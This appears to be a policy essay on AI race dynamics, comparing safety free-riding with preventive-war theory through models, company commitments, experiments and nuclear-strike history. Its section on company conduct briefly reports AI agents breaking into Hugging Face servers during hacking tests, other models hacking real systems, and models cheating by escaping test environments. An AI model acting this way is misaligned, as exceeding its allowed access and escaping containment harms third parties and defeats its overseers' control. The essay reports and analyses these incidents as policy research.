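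Kreps has a point that a longer race leaves more time for something to go wrong. If the chance that a misjudgment leads to war is 2 percent a year, the risk is about 18 percent over ten years and 4 percent over two. But racing faster probably raises the yearly risk. If it raised the risk to 10 percent a year, a two-year race would carry a 19 percent risk, slightly more than the ten-year race. In this example, the two-year race is safer only if it raises the yearly risk less than about fivefold.

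Her argument also assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of their computing clusters. She concedes that a country could lose out by opening up while its rival stayed secretive, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy.

More openness would reduce the danger of wars that start from misjudgment, but it would do less to prevent an attack caused by shifting power. If better information showed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would strengthen the case for attacking. Speed makes that problem worse, since a sudden shift in power can cause a war that a gradual one would not. The theory supports Brundage on this point.

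The two also expect AGI at very different times. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that AI was arguably already beginning to speed up its own development, because code-writing programs had become so important to AI engineering. If so, governments may have much less time than Kreps assumed to agree on what they will let each other see.

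## Where the two explanations predict different things

An AI race could end badly because every developer skimps on safety, or because a state attacks a rival that is gaining power relative to it. A race may show signs of both, so to tell the explanations apart we need to know what each predicts when conditions change.

The simplest difference is who does the damage. In the free-riding account, all the competitors cut corners, and one competitor's carelessness can spread to the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies are more averse to disaster than autocracies, much as they seem to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting.

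In the shifting-power account, the state in relative decline attacks, and the rising state may have done nothing except grow more powerful. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, sets out the argument for MAIM in this form, with China sabotaging an American project to avoid being disempowered and the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. This could happen without anyone having been careless.

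Bad behavior by a laggard could fit either explanation, because race models often predict that the weaker competitor takes bigger risks. A laggard that drops its own safety tests to win is free-riding, while one that disables the leader's data center to keep it from winning is waging preventive war. The explanations also predict trouble from laggards in different positions. A laggard has the most reason to cut corners when it is close enough to win, and the most reason to attack when it expects to fall behind for good.

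### Six changes and what should follow

In the table, the free-riding column includes the contest for the prize, because most race models combine the two.

| Change | Free-riding account | Shifting-power account | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared catastrophe risk rises | More care in most models | Nothing about accidents, but a reckless project gives rivals another reason to attack | They disagree if an attack could prevent the catastrophe |
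| More developers join | Less safety in most models | No clear prediction | Shifting power says little |
| The leader's gap widens | Usually more safety | Attack more likely | They disagree |
| Capabilities become visible | Usually more safety, but less in a close race that small leads decide | Fewer mistaken attacks, but the commitment problem remains | They agree in part |
| Fighting becomes costlier | Nothing directly | Attack less likely | Free-riding says nothing |
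| Side payments become possible | More safety | Attack less likely if the payment comes first | They agree, except on timing |

In most race models, developers take more care when a shared catastrophe would do them more harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in their model, safety never falls as the average harm from a disaster rises. Tan's model is an exception because a competitor in it cannot prevent the catastrophe by holding back.

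The theory of shifting power leaves out accidents, but a government has an extra reason to stop a rival's project by force if it thinks the project could kill its own citizens. In the earlier example, the declining state attacked only if war would cost it less than 4. Suppose that leaving the rival alone carried a 20 percent chance of an accident in the next period that would cost the declining state 5, and that an attack would remove this danger. Waiting would be worth 0.1 instead of 1, and the state would attack if war cost it less than 4.9.

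In the free-riding explanation, each extra developer usually makes the safety problem worse, because the others have one more rival to beat and the newcomer also ignores the harm it does to them. In the preventive-war explanation, the effect depends much more on who the newcomer is. Another American start-up would barely change China's position, but a third superpower would give more governments reason to fear each other.

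A third superpower could also make an attack less attractive, since bombing one project would leave another running. Lagging states might free-ride on each other's attacks. If each of two laggards would gain 4 from stopping the leader, but whichever attacked would lose 3 by doing so, either would attack if it were the only laggard, but each would prefer that the other attacked.

The two explanations disagree most clearly about how the size of the leader's gap affects risk. When small leads decide the race and each side can see the other's capability, the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the same result as that of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead allows more care. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity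 is high.

In the shifting-power account, a quickly growing lead frightens the other side into attacking, while a large, steady lead gives it no new reason to fight. A shrinking lead can be dangerous too, because a country about to lose its monopoly on AGI may attack to keep it, as Burdette and Demelash found. So the race models mostly predict danger when competitors are close, and the theory of preventive war predicts it when their relative positions are about to change quickly. A long, stable tie between two states would be a good test, because it should produce plenty of corner-cutting but little reason for preventive attack.

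**Expected losses from war.** Heavier expected losses make a preventive attack less likely. The free-riding account makes no prediction about their effect, because its competitors never fight. They could still affect safety indirectly. Under MAIM, the fear of sabotage discourages a dash for dominance, so a state that no longer feared sabotage might race harder. If the expected losses ruled out an attack, governments could fear each other's progress for years without attacking, while their developers kept cutting corners on safety.

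**Side payments.** In the first section's example, Alder would lose $800 million by running an extra month of tests that would spare the rest of the world $9.8 billion. A payment of a little over $800 million would therefore be enough to get Alder to run the tests, if it did not also fear losing the race. The people who benefit might free-ride on each other's contributions, but they could pay after seeing the test results. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that agreements to share technology, or payments to laggards, might keep weak competitors from racing at all.

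A payment can also stop a preventive attack, but it has to arrive before power shifts. The declining state needed 2.2 in the first period to prefer peace, and the whole prize for that period was worth only 1. If the rising state could hand over another 1.2 from another source, there would be no war, and the rising state would end up with 6 instead of the 4 it could expect from fighting. A promise to pay later would not work, because the rising state would have no reason to keep it.

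### When rivals can see each other's capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness safer than secrecy unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win. In their model, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and a number called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a 0.3 lead in performance wins 57 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 82 percent if it is 5, and 95 percent if it is 10.

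Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. A race is never more dangerous when the states know neither capability than when each knows only its own. In one of their examples, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, a race in which each state knows both capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

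When states can see each other's progress, the danger comes from near-ties, in which both know that a small cut in safety might win the race, but when progress is secret, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble by cutting safety. As luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting safety improves a state's chances less. States in a near-tie then quickly become more careful, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's progress changes its behavior more slowly.

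Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also set off a race, though it was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. South Africa avoided a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. They are also better evidence that countries hurried than that they skipped precautions.

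Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built, and American scientists had started to keep their results secret. If AI follows the same course, openness would help most in the early years and could become dangerous near the end. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because its companies can respond to what they see by slowing down together, while the states studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose their safety levels only once.

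Emery-Xu and colleagues deliberately leave out preventive attack. They doubt that a race whose winner might gain an enormous advantage is well described as bargaining over shares of a prize. But their results about openness do not carry over to a commitment problem, which remains even with complete information.

Openness can prevent an attack on a state that has no dangerous program, but it can also show a frightened government when it needs to act. Bas and Coe (2016), whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, model a strong state watching a weaker one arm. In their model, an estimate of how soon the weapons will be finished predicts preventive war better than the fact that the weaker state is arming.

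The effect of a disclosure should depend on what it reveals. If two states learn that they are nearly level and likely to stay that way, the race models predict that they will cut corners, while the theory of preventive war gives neither a reason to attack. If they learn that one is about to pull far ahead, the race models usually predict that the leader can be careful and the laggard may give up, while the theory of preventive war predicts that the laggard may attack.

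### How each danger feeds the other

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity might be high because the states are already rivals or because losing the race could seriously harm the loser's security. Countries developing a new fighter jet, by contrast, are unlikely to take huge risks with safety, because coming second does them little harm. Roussel and colleagues measure the winner's advantage partly by how quickly winning turns into military power. In both models, fear of a rival's future dominance makes winning more important, which weakens safety.

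When small leads decide the race and capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.4. If its government comes to fear domination by the other side and enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster if it wins.

Enmity also makes free-riding worse. If both states' precautions matter equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each provides less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The reduction is a quarter at an enmity of 0.5 and half at an enmity of 1. It grows with enmity because a state that hates to lose sees no benefit in making its rival's success safer.

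Carelessness can make an attack more likely, because skipping tests makes a shift in power look faster. In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning a war could go from 50 to 70 percent over ten periods without giving its rival a reason to attack. If the rising state rushed and made the same gain in two periods, its rival would attack at once, because the rising state could no longer compensate it quickly enough. A leader that expects an attack might also cut more corners to shorten the period when it is vulnerable.

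This cycle can break. Abraham and colleagues suggest that rapid development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development. A rival that sees such accidents may also doubt that the leader will ever control a system powerful enough to be a threat. But if the cycle is real, we would expect developers to cut more corners when governments become more afraid of each other, even if the commercial rewards stay the same.

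### Adding shared risk to a rivalry between states

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, begins with rivalry between the United States and China and adds the danger of catastrophe at the end. In the simplest version, the two countries play a prisoner's dilemma once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both choose it.

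Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because repeated play often helps rivals cooperate. Abraham and colleagues note that this benefit depends on having no known last round, since a country that knows when the game ends has no reason to cooperate in the final round, and so none in the round before it. Repetition could also do harm if winning one round made a country stronger in the next, because a small loss today would then shift power.

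Finally, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create conditions for cooperation. An example with invented payoffs shows how this might work. Two countries get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 6 and the other gets 1, so both will compete. But if each country that competes also adds an expected loss from catastrophe to both countries, and that loss is greater than 1, each does better to cooperate, whatever the other does. If a wonder weapon raises the lone competitor's payoff from 6 to 9 and cuts the other's from 1 to 0, the loss has to be greater than 4 for this to hold.

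In this example, the shared danger encourages restraint, but the prospect of a sudden military advantage makes it harder. Whether governments cooperate depends on which they take more seriously. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if both governments accept this, a commitment problem could still prevent it if restraint left one of them free to break out later.

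The cooperation that Root describes supports nonproliferation. The United States and China could work together to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists or other countries while still racing each other. That would reduce a danger they share, but it would give neither a better guarantee of how the other would use AGI.

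## What AI companies have done

AI companies have cut back on safety when rivals were close and asked for limits they would accept only if the limits applied to everyone, as they would if free-riding and the contest for the prize explain their behavior. But they have also withheld products and stopped work when no law required it, which the theory in its simplest form does not predict.

### Safety work under competition

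OpenAI and Anthropic both take account of their rivals in their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of risk. OpenAI may now relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and finds that doing so does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. *Time* magazine reported that the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

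Anthropic's condition about leading fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause fits an assurance problem, in which each party is careful only if it expects the others to be careful too.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to examine new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

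The accidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, so its losses are a small real-world example of the hazard externality.

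Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI lacked safeguards its own framework calls for. OpenAI had rated its newest model "High" risk in cybersecurity, which is supposed to trigger tighter security and protection against deceptive behavior when staff use the model heavily for research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a later *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

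None of this proves that competition caused the failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists British government researchers among those who disclosed that models had cheated on such tests by leaving the test environment. Those researchers have no product to rush to market, so underestimating what the models could do was probably part of the problem.

### The White House accord

Washington responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

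Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure those controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The signatories left open whether to make these steps law later. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and companies do not have to publish their audit results.

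Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Earlier in the year, Bengio and colleagues had warned in the International AI Safety Report that there is limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work.

Li Gan applied the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to the accord and found that the accord would not slow the race. Each company could still choose what share of its computing power to use for capability research, so each would still use 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 75 percent. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since companies that can choose their speed have the same reasons to hurry as before.

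In Gan's model, if audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on capability research, it would be 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research 50 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 51 percent at the same pace of capability research. But the companies would speed up in response, which would bring it back to 59 percent.

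The first of these results is probably too pessimistic. A company that spent 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capability research would have nothing left to spend on serving customers. The companies in Gan's model accept this because the model leaves out what they earn from customers during the race. Real companies need that income, so extra safety spending would probably come partly out of capability research.

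The accord might also affect speed in a way that Gan's model leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their most advanced systems from each other. An outside auditor who could confirm that nobody was racing in secret would make a slowdown easier to sustain. But rivals would have to learn what the auditor found, and the accord lets each company decide whether to share its audit results.

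### What one company can achieve alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three companies slows down and the other two do not have to. In the table, all three start at 50 percent, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| The restrained company's compute for capability research | Its rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three were bound to the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
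| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that nearly stopped its capability research would provide about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would. That is a lot for one company, but the company would give up most of its chance of winning the prize, and its rivals would get much of the benefit.

A short pause is weak evidence that a company is not free-riding. In Gan's model, a racing company that delays for a month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, but gains back about the same amount because the delay lowers its own risk. An 11-day pause would therefore lose it about 1 percent and gain it about 1 percent, so even a free-riding company could pause briefly with little net loss. A long pause that a company kept up while its rivals moved ahead would be much stronger evidence.

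### Companies that held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking. According to Fortune (2026), it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in June. The restriction gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool, and it cost Anthropic sales in the meantime. But it did not limit how fast Anthropic developed its next model. Companies can restrict access to their models and still race at full speed to build more capable ones.

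Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability instead. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Because Moonshot publishes its models' weights, it cannot cut off users who turn out to be criminals, which makes it more important to leave dangerous skills out of them.

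OpenAI came closest to slowing the race itself. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By its own account, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

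OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but it did so after failures of its own containment. A company that discovers its systems are more dangerous than it thought has a selfish reason to stop and fix them, because an escaped system could hurt the company as well as everyone else. The free-riding account allows for some precautions by such a company but predicts that it will take too few. Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to judge whether it paused for long enough.

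### The calls for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

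These statements are compatible with free-riding. People in a collective-action problem often ask for a rule that binds everyone, and they can sincerely want one while continuing to race. The only step Amodei said Anthropic would take on its own was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman promised to do the same. Seventeen days later, both companies signed an accord that did not limit how fast signatories could develop AI.

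The proposal became more specific on November 30, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

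Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. If so, the limit would redirect the race without slowing it much. The exchange was still some progress, because competitors cannot keep to a shared limit unless they agree on how to measure it.

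### Other reasons to hold back

Companies that look responsible may only be protecting their reputations. Amodei's essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reports in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Over the summer, lawmakers from both parties and state law enforcement officials had already demanded scrutiny of AI companies' security. A chief executive who expects regulation may well prefer to propose the rules himself.

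Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, at least about hacking, because the victim of a break-in can often be identified and can sue. This may help explain why Anthropic, Moonshot and OpenAI all showed restraint over cybersecurity, where the harm is easiest to trace. The theory predicts that companies will take more care where they bear more of the damage, and much less care over disasters too large for any company to pay for. So far there are few examples of companies giving up much to prevent such disasters.

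Public anger and pressure from Congress cannot explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, because the worst incidents became public only over the summer. They fit OpenAI's pauses and the September statements much better.

Critics also suspect the leading companies of protecting their profits. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's argument would stop open-source AI and concentrate economic power in Anthropic. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones. Both measures could hurt competitors more than Anthropic, since a large company can afford tests that a small one can't. Gan's model partly supports the critics on open source. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead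 and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, although Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

Altman and Brockman's proposal is harder to explain this way. A limit on the most capable models would bind the leading companies first and let others catch up. But the leaders could also spend less on research and more on serving customers. A good common rule would be both safer for everyone and profitable for the companies, so we can infer little about their motives from their support for one.

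### People in an idealized race

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the incentives themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Players were paired, and each played a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

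A winner who had chosen the unsafe option could lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players who tied faced the same risk, and a player who finished behind faced none.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each player gets 59 points if both always choose the safe option, and can expect about 7 if both always choose the unsafe one. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, and can expect about 99. Each player is therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

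The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which they added later, does seem to have produced more unsafe play, although one figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

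The opponent's previous choice mattered most. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution against reading the result as cause and effect.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, and it supports only the narrower claim that falling behind sometimes goes with unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the pattern reversed, and those in front were more likely to do it again.

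### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*) had seven AI language models play the same game, with two to five companies in each race. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs, the state of the race and the final scoring.

Some models could state the rules well but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated what a choice was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or just changing its answer labels, could change how it played. Models that chose the unsafe option about equally often could respond quite differently to opponents and to their position in the race. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as Pham and colleagues added competitors, so the experiment does not clearly support the prediction that more developers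 make a race more dangerous.

The experiment with language models provides little evidence about companies, and Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human players. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with AI agents, because an unsafe move that looks like a response to competition may result from a calculation error.

The human experiment is more relevant, but its players were volunteers with at most two minutes for each decision, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and months to deliberate. Its best evidence is that people match what their rivals do. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its safeguards would also lead it to match its rivals. Matching can also spread caution, since a safe move by one player made the other more likely to switch to safe play.

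Neither experiment tests free-riding on safety. A cautious rival was easier to beat, but its caution did not make the other player's winnings safer. A version in which one player's unsafe choice could wipe out both players' winnings would be much closer to the problem AI companies face.

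## What governments have done

The theory of shifting power is about governments, so it can be tested against what they have done. There are no reports of a government attacking another country's AI project to stop it from succeeding. Governments have attacked nuclear programs for that reason, and those attacks are the closest precedent. The United States has so far relied on export controls to hold back rivals in AI without using force.

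### Attacks on nuclear programs

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country that had no nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks took place in wars that had other causes. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq hit each other's reactors in the 1980s. These cases are weaker evidence for preventive war because the two sides were already fighting, so attacking one more target added little to the losses and risks they faced.

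Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities. They argue that an attack is more likely if the two countries have fought before, if the country seeking the bomb is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies conflict. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not hold governments back, and that governments would accept serious consequences if they thought the other country might use the bomb or become more aggressive once it had one.

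This fits the theory, because an old enemy is more likely to impose harsh terms once it is stronger. The statistical link with past fighting is also fairly strong. The estimate, 2.845, is almost three times its standard error, and Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. But rerunning the code does not show that the finding would hold in new cases, and attacks are so rare that a handful can decide the result. The data also mix attacks with plans that governments dropped, so they are better evidence of what makes a government consider an attack than of what makes it carry one out.

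Israel carried out the two best-known peacetime strikes. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq could start it up. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel did not officially admit to the attack for more than ten years, and Syria, which denied that the building was a reactor, did not strike back.

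Iran was a much harder target. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, air defenses and senior officers on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with attacks on three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller salvo at an American base in Qatar. Both attackers must have expected some retaliation but attacked anyway, as we would expect from Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings.

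It is less clear how much the strikes achieved. After the 1981 strike, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The 2025 strikes wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but afterwards inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Why the United States left China's program alone

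In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites, as Israel later attacked Iraq's. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing the sites or sending in covert paramilitary teams, according to the National Security Archive (2001), and American officials talked about military action with senior officials from Taiwan. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to Strangle the Baby in the Cradle*, quote the head of the American arms control agency, who recalled that Kennedy had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves". Kennedy also had the diplomat Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, what he thought about China getting the bomb. Khrushchev did not answer, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports, and the prospect of a Chinese bomb was still one of the main subjects in Washington after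 Lyndon Johnson became president.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a country as strong as the United States was then should have been quick to attack. In the earlier example, a state with a 50% chance of winning attacked only if that chance was about to fall by more than about 7 percentage points. A state with a 90% chance would attack over a fall of little more than 2 points, because it has more to lose by waiting.

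The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. One explanation is that officials came to expect almost no shift in power. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study which argued that a Chinese bomb need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia. According to the study, China would remain far weaker even with intercontinental missiles. The United States would face much the same problems as before, such as border probes, small wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries, so "present policies require no change". Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favorably.

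The article's title gives one study a lot of credit, but there were other reasons not to attack. An attack would have risked a wider war in Asia and might only have delayed the program. The study is still a useful precedent for AI because its method was to work out what exactly the new weapon would let China do. Fearon uses the same method to argue that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence. Jacob Stokes also uses it in *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study of five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, including faster growth, new military capabilities and influence over what people read and believe. Stokes concludes that AGI would not automatically produce power and might sometimes fail to do so.

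### What the bomb itself changes

In 1981, 2007 and 2025, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the targets did not. Fuhrmann and Kreps cannot show whether having nuclear weapons protects a country, because their data cover only countries that did not yet have them.

The nearest thing to a test of the preventive-war explanation came in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China had already tested atomic and hydrogen bombs, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union was much stronger and had good reason to fear what China might become, but it did not carry out the strike.

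A country without nuclear weapons can sometimes deter an attack too. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor but was wary, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. The prospect of retaliation seems to have mattered in this case, whatever its average effect in the data.

The record suggests that a strike on American or Chinese AI projects would be much riskier than the strikes on Iraq and Syria. However, destroying a data center, unlike destroying a missile silo, would not weaken the victim's ability to retaliate, so an attacker might persuade itself that the response would be mild. The record is more worrying for countries that host advanced data centers but have no nuclear weapons.

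### Chip controls as prevention without force

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department justified the rules by citing the chips' military uses, including the design of nuclear weapons. A few weeks earlier President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. Chips are an obvious place to apply pressure because the current route to more capable AI depends on gathering large numbers of specialized chips in massive data centers (CNAS, 2025).

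Sullivan's aim is close to what the theory predicts for a leading state that expects a rival to catch up, but it is weak evidence that American leaders fear a decisive shift in power. In Fearon's model, the less a state loses by stopping a rival, the smaller the shift that makes it worthwhile. Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips, estimated in April 2025 that new restrictions on its H20 chip would cost it about $5.5 billion. That is very little compared with the cost of a war, so a government might accept it because of ordinary worries about trade or conventional weapons. Some businesses also stand to gain from restrictions. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

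Washington has also loosened the controls several times. It let H20 sales resume within months, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) take the loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. According to a CNAS newsletter (2026), American policymakers had still not settled in September how far to restrict China's access to the best chips, or whether to restrict it at all.

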